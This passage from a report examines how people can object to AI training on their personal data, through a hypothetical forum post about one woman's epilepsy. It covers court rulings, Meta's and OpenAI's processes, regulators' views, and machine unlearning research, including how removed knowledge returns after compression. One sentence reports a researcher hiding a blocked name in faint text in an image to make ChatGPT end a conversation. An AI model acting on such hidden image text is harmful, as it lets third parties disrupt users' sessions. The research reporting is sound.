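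The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits. Verbraucherzentrale NRW had suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with the chatbot. The judges did not consider any alternative reliable enough. They also gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that anyone could find them through a search engine.

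The court was stricter with Meta on what users could reasonably expect. It found that they had to expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the date in Meta's first announcement. AI companies' routine scraping of the web did not change this. For older posts, the court relied on the objection form. Users had about six weeks to object before training started, and the judges found the form simple enough for an average user.

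This reasoning does not work for people like Anna, as the judges acknowledged. A person whose data is in someone else's account cannot prevent the training, whether or not they use Facebook. The court still decided in Meta's favour because it considered the harm fairly small. Meta removes some identifying details, and a fact that appears only once in a huge dataset is unlikely to come out of the model unchanged. Meta also told the court that it would not use data again in later training after an objection, so the information would gradually "fade" from the model. That may be true of a model that Meta keeps training, but not of weights that other people have already downloaded.

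The part on sensitive data is more useful to Anna. The court agreed that Meta's dataset contained health data about people who had not published it themselves. But it relied on *GC and Others*, the search engine case that the EDPB also uses, and concluded that the ban in Article 9 applies only once the person asks for removal. If that is right, Anna could "activate" the ban by pointing Meta to the Facebook post. Her ordinary objection would not be enough, because it covers only her account and does not identify the post. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges were not entirely sure of this point and left open whether to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice in full proceedings.

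The ruling gives little support to companies that scraped the forum. The judges wrote that web scraping would intrude much further on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not apply to it.

### noyb's criticism

noyb thinks Meta should have to ask for consent. It sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025, arguing that the Court of Justice had already refused to accept legitimate interests as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising, so they could hardly justify AI training. It also doubted that Meta could honour other rights, such as erasure, once training was over.

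Regulators have not fully settled the question. Judin's rule of thumb is that companies need consent to train AI on personal data, and that an opt-out is enough only for less sensitive data or particularly important purposes. Hamburg's authority had planned its own emergency procedure against Meta but dropped it after the Cologne ruling to support a common European position. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards worked. A complaint about the practice was still open in Ireland in November 2026.

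Much of the dispute is about people who do not respond. An objection form lets Meta use the posts of everyone who ignores its notification, whereas a consent requirement would force it to leave those posts out. Consent from account holders alone would not protect Anna either, because the person who wrote about her could agree.

### The terms of October 2026

In October 2026 Meta announced new terms for business accounts that would have required companies to let it use "any content" from the domains, web pages or URLs they had connected to their accounts, including for training. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes the anger of artists and small businesses that depend on Facebook and Instagram. Meta moved the start from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. Critics pointed out that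 the wording still allowed a lot of scraping.

A Norwegian court then barred Meta from introducing the terms until a final ruling on their legality, in a case supported by 180 media companies. Britain's competition authority opened an investigation into whether the terms were "exploitative" and gave publishers too little choice, according to Euronews' *UK probes Meta over 'exploitative' new terms for media* (2026). *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reports that Meta paused the change entirely in early November and that its old terms remain in force.

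If the choir forum's operator had connected the forum to a business account, it would have agreed to these terms for a website full of other people's posts. They would not have bound Anna, and Meta would still have needed a legal basis for using data about her. But she would have had no reason to suspect that Meta was reading the forum. It is also unclear whether an objection made through a personal account would have covered text from a connected website.

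### OpenAI's request route

OpenAI has a similar problem with most of its training data, because it collects text from the public web about people who may never have used ChatGPT. Its help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, lets anyone ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving out certain information about them. OpenAI treats this as a request for erasure or an objection.

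The request has to include:

- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers
- links to the chats in which they appear
- precise reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate
- proof of identity, such as a government ID
- a contact email address

A legal representative can make the request on another person's behalf. The wording of the reasons resembles the test that the Court of Justice set for search engines in 2014, when it ruled that people could have certain results for their name removed.

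OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against other interests, such as freedom of expression. Information about a private individual's health counts in favour of removal, especially if the person did not intentionally make it public. OpenAI is more likely to refuse if the information relates to someone's public or professional role, contributes to reporting on matters of public importance, or comes from an official register. It does not investigate disputed facts itself, so a person who complains about a false statement should send evidence. An earlier version of the form, quoted by The Decoder, also warned that a request does not guarantee removal.

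Anna would have a good case on the merits, since she is a private person and the sentence is about her health. But she would have difficulty providing the chat link, because she would first have to get ChatGPT to mention her epilepsy. If it did not, she would have nothing to link to, even if it might mention her epilepsy to an employer who worded the question differently.

If OpenAI accepts a request, the information should no longer appear in ChatGPT's answers. The thread stays on the forum, and search engines can still find it. OpenAI does not explain on the page how it blocks the information. It asks people whether the data is a name, an email address, a phone number or a web address, so that its staff can find it quickly. If ChatGPT had found the thread through a web search, blocking its address would be far more precise than blocking a name.

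### What OpenAI can find in its training data

A request to keep data out of the next model is different from a request to stop an answer. OpenAI explained how it handles the first kind in a case that began in the Netherlands. The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how a person asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets, and complained that October to the Dutch regulator, which passed the complaint to the DPC. The DPC wrote to OpenAI in September 2024, and OpenAI sent a fuller answer three weeks later, 16 months after the original request.

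The person was still dissatisfied and objected to training on their data. OpenAI replied that its training data is unstructured and has no index by person. It said it could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find everything about someone. A search for the person's email address found nothing. OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

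The DPC closed the case because the person did not write again, so it never decided whether an email search is enough. The search would fail for Anna, as DROP would, because the thread does not contain her email address.

OpenAI does not report objections separately, so its published figures do not help much in judging how it treats them. According to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and denied 1.7% of them. It also received 76,626 correction requests and denied 1.4%. Many of these requests probably came from ChatGPT users managing their own accounts, since OpenAI gives failure to verify an account as a typical reason for denial.

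### noyb's two complaints

noyb has filed two complaints about false statements that ChatGPT made about people. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers about the person, but only by suppressing other information about them as well. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not given the person proper access to their data.

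The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, according to the complaint by noyb (2025). OpenAI sent him a standard reply when he contacted it.

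noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output, fine-tune the model so that it no longer produces such answers, and restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime. It also suggested a fine. The legal argument was the GDPR's principle of accuracy. An objection under Article 21 would have been an awkward fit, because the murders were not in any source that OpenAI could leave out.

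noyb wanted to keep the case in Norway and argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales. That did not work. By June 2025 the DPC had taken over as lead regulator, and the case was still pending about 20 months after noyb filed it, according to noyb's case page. The 2024 complaint took a similar path. Austria's regulator first attempted a settlement and then concluded that it was not solely responsible. The file reached the DPC's complaints unit in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending late that year. There is no known decision in either case.

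The second complaint concedes that the false story may be less likely to recur because OpenAI has since released a version of ChatGPT that can search the web. A better model can therefore stop repeating a false story about one person without anyone ruling on the complaint, and can make a different mistake about someone else.

### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and would stop at it with an error message. They soon found other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

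OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and restored it. The error appeared in ChatGPT but not when developers used the same models through OpenAI's API, which suggests an output filter rather than a change to the models' weights.

A filter like this is easy to run and reliable, because it works regardless of what the model has learned or how someone words the question. But, as with a name in the Apertus filter, blocking "Anna Berg" would affect everyone with that name. ChatGPT would fail for every Anna Berg who wanted help with her CV, every teacher with an Anna Berg on a class list, and anyone summarising an article that mentioned one. Blocking can also be abused. After the 2024 incident, one researcher showed that hiding a blocked name in faint letters in an image could make ChatGPT break off a conversation.

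The block would also miss answers that describe Anna without naming her, and a curious employer who saw an error at her name could infer that she had probably complained about something.

OpenAI could reduce the harm to other people by blocking only answers that connect the name with epilepsy. The filter would then have to contain the fact that an Anna Berg has epilepsy. It would still suppress correct answers about any other Anna Berg with the same condition, unless it could tell them apart by details such as the town or the choir.

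### What a common format would change

Meta can use a person's account to confirm who is objecting and to find that person's own material, as BigCode could with the GitHub login. OpenAI can do the same for ChatGPT conversations, as its promise in the Dutch case shows. The two companies differ less when the data comes from the web, where both ask the person for details and documents.

For Facebook and Instagram users who only want to exclude their own posts, a format such as DPV would add little, because the form is already quick. It could help them send one objection to many companies, as long as each company could link the message to the right account. It would be more useful for posts on other people's accounts. Anna could list the address of the post on the choir's page and mark it as health data, which would give Meta the specific request that the Cologne court had in mind. Meta would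 have to build a process for such requests and check that she was the person in the post.

Meta now tells users only that it has accepted their objection. It could also use coded replies to tell them that the objection applies to future training and does not cover other people's posts.

A common format could separate requests to keep data out of training from requests to keep it out of answers, which OpenAI's help page partly merges. To keep her data out of training, Anna could send a quotation from the thread. If OpenAI can search its training data for an email address, it can presumably search for a sentence too, although it has described searching only for verified identifiers. Her ID would not verify a quotation, but OpenAI could accept weaker proof, because excluding one sentence from a corpus by mistake does far less damage than blocking a name by mistake.

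For objections to a chatbot's answers, the format could include the evidence OpenAI now requests, including the chat link and the reasons. This would save Anna some typing if she wrote to several chatbot companies, but each would still weigh her privacy against the public interest and might decide differently.

Both companies have reasons to keep their own forms. Meta's form is simple because it covers only what the logged-in user posted, so nobody can use it to remove someone else's posts. OpenAI cites freedom of expression, and its demands for ID and examples make it harder for a stranger or a politician to suppress accurate information. These concerns are legitimate, and a common format would have to address them, but they do not explain why a person with a plausible health claim has to make ChatGPT reveal her illness before OpenAI will consider keeping it out of its answers.

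## Removing one person from a trained model

If OpenAI accepts Anna's request and blocks ChatGPT's answers about her epilepsy, the underlying model stays the same. She can demand a change to the model itself only if data protection law covers its weights, and regulators have disagreed about whether it does. Even where the law covers them, developers have no cheap and reliable way to remove one person's information from a model.

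### Whether weights contain personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that trained language models do not contain personal data. By its reasoning, text is split into tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. The authority concludes that weights record patterns of language and lack the targeted connection to a person that an IP address or a vehicle identification number has.

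Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce personal details from their training data. The authority doubts that this changes the legal position, because a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and takes proportionate effort. It mentions an attack that used only $200 worth of queries, but the researchers also needed expertise and nine terabytes of text to check the results against.

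On this view, a company that stores a language model on its server is not processing personal data, and unlawful training by the developer does not make the company's use of the model unlawful. Anna could still exercise her rights over a chatbot's input and output, but not over the model. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch notes that other regulators disagree.

The EDPB (2024) rejected Hamburg's view as a general rule five months later, in Opinion 28/2024. It found that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. Some models, such as a voice generator fine-tuned to imitate one individual, can never be anonymous. Regulators have to assess the others case by case.

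A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one used only by a company's staff. The developer has to document its tests, and showing that a model resists one kind of attack doesn't show that it resists others.

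The test applies to "any data subject", so a model that revealed one sentence about Anna could fail it even if it revealed nothing about anyone else.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) explains how to tell whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's data. If one model is trained on a dataset that includes records about Anna, and another on the same dataset without them, their conclusions about her can be compared. A conclusion that both models support comes from general patterns in the population. A conclusion that only the first model supports relies on her records. Few developers would pay for a second training run to make this comparison, but it clearly defines what removal should achieve.

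The draft also weakens Hamburg's point about effort, because the EDPB considers most known techniques for re-identifying people increasingly accessible and expects AI agents to make them even cheaper. Anna's employer could also ask a chatbot a question without needing nine terabytes of text.

The chatbot is unlikely to answer from memory. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Anna's sentence appears once, as far as she knows. But *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes recovering passages that had appeared in only one document, including names and phone numbers. A developer can reasonably tell Anna that her sentence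 probably can't be recovered from the model, but can't guarantee it.

Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to California law, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" (quoted in Francis, Do and Gray, *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*). The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

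An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, referred to model weights instead of AI systems. The change could matter to Anna because a developer might argue that a chatbot with a good output filter is no longer capable of producing her data, even though its weights have not changed. The earlier version would also have stopped businesses from treating scraped web pages as publicly available information. The enacted law does not, so a developer can still use the exclusion for publicly available information against her.

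A coalition of industry groups complained in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) that the bill did not define AI systems and would create confusion where none had existed. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, told the board of the state's privacy agency that the bill underscored existing law.

According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), published by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, people can exercise their rights over a training dataset and over any model that is not anonymous. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous. It says the developer should tell the person whether it has applied the request to the data or to the model.

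If the developer can show that it cannot identify Anna in the model, it can rely on Article 11 of the GDPR. It should then tell her, where possible, what further information would help identify her, and test the model with a prepared list of prompts. If the tests are inconclusive, the CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorised her data.

### Whether difficulty excuses a refusal

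Suppose Anna objects and the developer replies that it can't remove her post from the weights. Under Article 21, the developer needs compelling legitimate grounds to continue using the data. The difficulty of removal is unlikely to qualify, because it makes stopping expensive but doesn't show that the model needs a sentence about her epilepsy. The developer also created the difficulty by training on scraped text with no way to undo it. If regulators accepted this excuse, developers would benefit from making their models harder to correct.

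The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce took a similar position in 2024, writing that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a duty nobody can perform needs a different form. CERRE is a think tank, and Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project. It agrees that impossibility does not exempt a developer from the GDPR, but points to the EU Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on search engines, which accepted removing links as sufficient erasure even though the pages stayed online. CERRE expects that courts will have to interpret the right to erasure similarly for trained models, and would keep retraining as a last resort.

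The National Law Review doubts that filtering a model's output is comparable to removing a link from a search engine. A search engine that removes a link undoes its own contribution to the harm, and the person can check that it has done so, whereas an output filter leaves the data in the weights. This objection is strongest for released models like Apertus, because anyone can run the weights without the filter. It is weaker when a company keeps its weights private and controls every answer.

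The commentary also argues that the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines in effect ask developers for a defensible record of diligence, such as the filters they applied and the requests they honoured. It says the EDPB should acknowledge this, because the kind of duty determines what a regulator can punish and what a claimant has to prove. Under a duty of diligence, Anna would have to show that the developer's procedures were careless, which is harder than showing that a chatbot revealed her illness.

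The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the cost of complying. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model, and the developer can in principle refuse because retraining is too expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a particular person received for a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Anna's data is sensitive, like the insurance claimant's, but retraining the model would be expensive, as in the public figure's case. The CNIL warns that if techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

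Regulators have stronger powers if the training was unlawful. According to Opinion 28/2024, they can order a developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

### Retraining the model

The most dependable way to remove a person's post from a trained model is to delete it from the corpus and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers call this exact unlearning because the new model has never processed the post, and they judge other methods by how closely the results match those of retraining. CERRE notes that deleting a record before training costs almost nothing, whereas retraining a state-of-the-art model can cost millions of dollars in computing alone.

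The CNIL allows developers to handle removal requests together at the next retraining. If that would take longer than the GDPR allows for a reply, the developer can use filters in the meantime. After retraining, the developer must supply the new model to its users and, if necessary, require them by contract to switch. BigCode imposed a similar duty on users of its corpus, The Stack, and old copies of a model are just as hard to recall as old copies of a corpus.

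A new release may not remove the influence of Anna's post, either. The developer may continue training the old weights, which were trained on her post, or use text generated by the old model to train the new one. It may also have deleted the corpus, in which case it can't repeat the training without her post. The CNIL does not require a developer that cannot identify people in its training data to keep the data just to answer their requests.

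### Retraining one part with SISA

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The software then combines the models' predictions to produce an answer, for example by majority vote. If Anna's post is in shard 7, the developer deletes it and retrains only the seventh model.

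Slices reduce the retraining further. The developer adds each shard's data one slice at a time, saving a copy of the model before each addition, and can then restart from the last copy that had not processed the post. For a single request, this saves at most about a third of the shard's retraining. On two fairly simple tasks, SISA was faster than retraining from scratch: 4.63 times as fast with shopping records and 2.45 times as fast with photographs of house numbers.

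The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. Suppose there are S shards and each request concerns one document in a random shard. One request misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so n requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^n. The expected number of shards to retrain is:

```
S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^n)
```

With 20 shards, the formula gives these results:

| Requests handled together | Expected shards to retrain | Share of all shards |
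|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

A hundred requests therefore take almost as much computation as retraining everything. Handling them one at a time would take the equivalent of five full training runs, because each request would require retraining on a twentieth of the data. If 30 documents in the corpus mentioned Anna, her request alone would affect about 16 of the 20 shards.

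Using more shards would reduce the share that needs retraining. With 1,000 of them, 100 requests would affect only about 95. But each model would learn from a thousandth of the corpus, and language models owe much of their ability to the amount of text they learn from. The developer would also have to run a thousand models to answer each question. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest placing data that people are likely to withdraw in the same shards. This works if the developer can predict who will object, but a developer would have had no reason to expect objections from a choir forum.

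*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a language model. Each data owner trains a separate module on its own data, and whoever runs the model can leave a module out without retraining the rest. A publisher could withdraw its archive this way. Anna's sentence, however, would be in the public web text used to train the part that all the modules share, so leaving out a module would not remove it.

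### Adjusting the existing weights

Approximate unlearning changes a finished model's weights in a short additional training run. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the model less likely to produce the texts in a "forget set", whose influence the developer wants to remove. Because the method has no natural stopping point, it can go on damaging the model until it no longer writes sensible text.

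Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a method with a built-in brake in *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO). A developer can combine it with ordinary training on a "retain set" of things the model should still know. The training software then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

```
L(θ) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)
       − λ × average over the retain set of log p_θ(y|x)

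where r = p_θ(y|x) / p_0(y|x)
```

Here x is a prompt, such as "Why did Anna Berg stop singing?", and y is the answer. p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with its current weights θ gives that answer, and p_0(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. Their ratio, r, starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. The developer chooses β, which controls how the brake works, and λ, which sets the weight of the retain set.

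The first line pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but scales the push by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1. If β is 1, it falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The push therefore fades once the model has mostly stopped giving the answer, whereas gradient ascent continues at full strength.

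To use NPO for Anna, the developer would have to include her illness in the forget set. The developer would also need a retain set that included other people called Anna Berg, other members of the choir and general facts about epilepsy, so that the model did not lose that information too.

### Experiments on removing people

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a benchmark that tests unlearning on fictional people. They had a language model invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200 and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors were invented, the models could not have learned about them anywhere else. The researchers could also train a comparison model without the authors to be removed, which is a small-scale version of the EDPB's comparison between D and D′.

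The TOFU benchmark compares the altered model with one that was never trained on the removed authors, who are fictitious. It tests whether the two models' answers are statistically distinguishable, and how much the altered model still knows about the remaining fictitious authors, real writers and the world in general. None of the standard methods tested was effective. Zhang, Lin and colleagues later reported reasonable results with negative preference optimization (NPO) when they removed half of the fictitious authors, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

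In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove 200 famous people from models that had learned about them in ordinary training. Each method started with only the person's name and the model, without a forget set or a retain set. The researchers tested the models with more than 13,000 questions and other prompts. Models that no longer answered a direct question were more likely to reveal the same fact when asked to fill in a blank or given a prompt designed to trick them. The models also lost knowledge about related subjects, and removing many people at once could make a model collapse.

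Anna's sentence should be easier to suppress than a celebrity's biography, but it would be harder to confirm that the suppression had worked. People generally know what a model would output about a celebrity, so they can notice when it is missing. If a model doesn't output Anna's sentence, the method might have worked, or the model might never have memorised the sentence.

*SemEval-2025 Task 4*, by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), describes a competition they organised that used material closer to the data of ordinary people. The material to remove included invented biographies with home addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. The winning team, from the National Technical University of Athens, scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that combined how well the model forgot this material with how well it kept what it was supposed to keep. The model's score on a general knowledge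 test fell from about 49% to about 44%. A developer is unlikely to accept such a loss to comply with one batch of requests.

In several experiments, the removed knowledge returned. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines models compressed by storing their weights with fewer digits. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge remained, and this rose to 83% when the model was compressed to four bits per weight.

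Removal methods that preserve a model's other knowledge change each weight only slightly, so rounding can turn the old and new values into the same number. People routinely compress released models this way to run them on cheaper computers, and could reverse Anna's removal by accident.

Further training can have a similar effect. Deeb and Roger (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024) removed a set of facts from a model and then retrained it on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. They also found that tests with recently added facts, like those in TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the model's main training. Anna's post was part of the main training, so a company that fine-tuned the model on other posts from the forum might bring hers back.

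*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest results against this kind of recovery. The researchers first suppressed the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method. They then added random noise to the weights of a copy of the model and trained that copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. Knowledge missing from those outputs mostly did not carry over. In small tests with language and arithmetic, the copy resisted recovery as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% of the computing needed for full retraining, which is hard to justify for removing a single person.

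These advances have not persuaded regulators that deletion works. In July 2026 the EDPB still described algorithms that "can guarantee deletion" as something technological progress might bring.

Unlearning can also draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that someone with access to both the original and the altered model can compare them to infer whose data the developer removed. If the weights were released, anyone who kept the old version could try this.

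### Acting before training

Leaving data out from the start gives more durable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material about dangerous biology out of the text they used to train models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. A developer that received Anna's objection in time could filter out her post with almost no effort. Opinion 28/2024 suggests a waiting period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights first.

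Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one item of training data can affect a model, and it protects people who never object. For two datasets that differ in one item, it guarantees that:

```
P(result | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result | D′) + δ
```

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the item can affect the trained model. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in 2025, was trained this way with an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion for passages of 1,024 tokens. Including a passage can therefore make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus the tiny allowance δ. If a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing Anna's sentence by coincidence, its chance after training on her post would still be negligible.

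The guarantee covers single passages, so it weakens for someone whose details appear in many. Providing it also lowers the model's quality. Google described VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of unprotected models from about five years earlier.

### Filtering the answers

If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends output filters, provided the developer can show they are effective and hard to circumvent. It prefers a general rule to a list of people who have objected. For example, software could detect names and other personal details in an answer and replace them with placeholders whenever the chatbot's purpose does not require them. Such a rule would protect Anna without her having to object, and it would avoid the name-blocking problems that ChatGPT users noticed in 2024.

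For a general chatbot, it is harder to decide when personal details serve a purpose. Someone who asks who wrote a novel needs a name in the answer. The CNIL therefore accepts a blacklist as a fallback, but warns that it can change the pattern of answers in ways that reveal who is on it. The developer has to keep the list secure and assess this risk. The developer should also give companies that run the model a way to apply the filter, as the Apertus project planned to do with its file of fingerprints.

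### What a model can still infer

Even removing the thread perfectly might not stop a chatbot from saying that Anna has epilepsy. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), A. Feder Cooper, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that removing training data and suppressing outputs can't substitute for each other. A filter hides information that is still in the weights, while a model retrained without certain documents may still be able to generate their contents by combining information from the rest of its training data.

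Suppose the corpus also contains a concert programme in which Anna thanks the staff of a neurology ward, and a local news report about an alto who had a seizure on stage. A capable model could connect the two and infer that she has epilepsy, even though the developer had deleted the thread as she asked and no other record stated it.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models posts by Reddit users and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right in up to 85% of cases. It inferred these details from the posts, so it did not need to have memorised anything about the writers.

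If a user pastes the thread into a chatbot, or the chatbot finds it through a web search, the chatbot can repeat what it contains, whatever the developer did to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues observed that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

The EDPB's draft on anonymisation offers a sensible way to divide responsibility. If a model trained without any of Anna's data would support the same conclusion about her, the conclusion does not make the weights her personal data. The chatbot's statement about her is still personal data, and she can object to it. The EDPB's comparison dataset, D′, excludes every record relating to her, including the programme and the news report, so deleting only the thread would not match it.

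Anna therefore needs both kinds of request, one about training and one about answers.

### What a request would have to contain

The DPV message Anna could already write identifies her, the use she objects to and the post. To act on a trained model, a developer's software would also need to know which record in the corpus she means, which model is involved and what kind of remedy she wants. All the `ex:` properties below are invented:

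```turtle
ex:post ex:sourceAddress "https://choir.example/threads/4821" ;
    ex:crawl "CC-MAIN-2024-10" ;             # which copy of the web
    ex:recordID "urn:uuid:..." .             # which page in that copy

ex:objection ex:concernsModel ex:model4 ;
    ex:requestedRemedy ex:ExcludeFromTraining, ex:SuppressOutput ;
    ex:evidence [
        ex:prompt "Why did Anna Berg stop singing?" ;
        ex:webSearch false ;
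        ex:testedOn "2026-12-01"^^xsd:date
    ] .

ex:model4 ex:trainingCutoff "2025-06-30"^^xsd:date .
```

The record identifier is the most useful part of the request. Common Crawl gives each saved page its own identifier, and FineWeb keeps it alongside the page's address and the name of the crawl. A developer that has kept these fields can find the post without searching for Anna's name. With SISA, it could also tell which shard to retrain. For large scraped datasets, the CNIL similarly suggests an index of web addresses so that the developer can look up the pages a person names. It also points out that the GDPR doesn't require developers to keep every address, so a request with the correct identifier may reach a company that has deleted the matching field.

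The training cutoff is the date after which the developer added no more data. Anna's software can use it to rule out models that cannot have learned from a particular crawl. For a thread from 2019, this excludes few current models, because earlier crawls may also contain the thread. The cutoff is more useful for future models. If the developer accepts her objection in December 2026, the first model that should reflect it is one whose corpus was still open then. The developer could give that model's cutoff in its reply, and should say whether it will train the model from scratch or continue from older weights.

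A separate field for the remedy would record which measure the developer took, which the status `RequestFulfilled` does not show. A developer that used approximate unlearning should also name the altered version in its reply and specify whether it tested that version after compression and further training.

The evidence field follows a suggestion in Opinion 28/2024 that people should be able to report memorised data along with the means to reproduce it. Recording whether web search was on helps show whether an answer came from the model or from the product around it. If the answer appears only with search on, the developer should check the search results before changing the weights. One test is not enough, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

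Evidence from prompts should be optional, though, unlike the chat link that OpenAI requires. A correct answer would not prove that the model had learned it from the thread. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), which the EDPB cites, explains why statistical tests do not solve this. Measuring a test's false positive rate requires a comparable model that was certainly not trained on the data, and outsiders rarely have one.

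A record identifier is better evidence because it shows that the post was in the corpus. Anna could get one only if the corpus builder let her search by web address, as BigCode lets programmers search The Stack by username.
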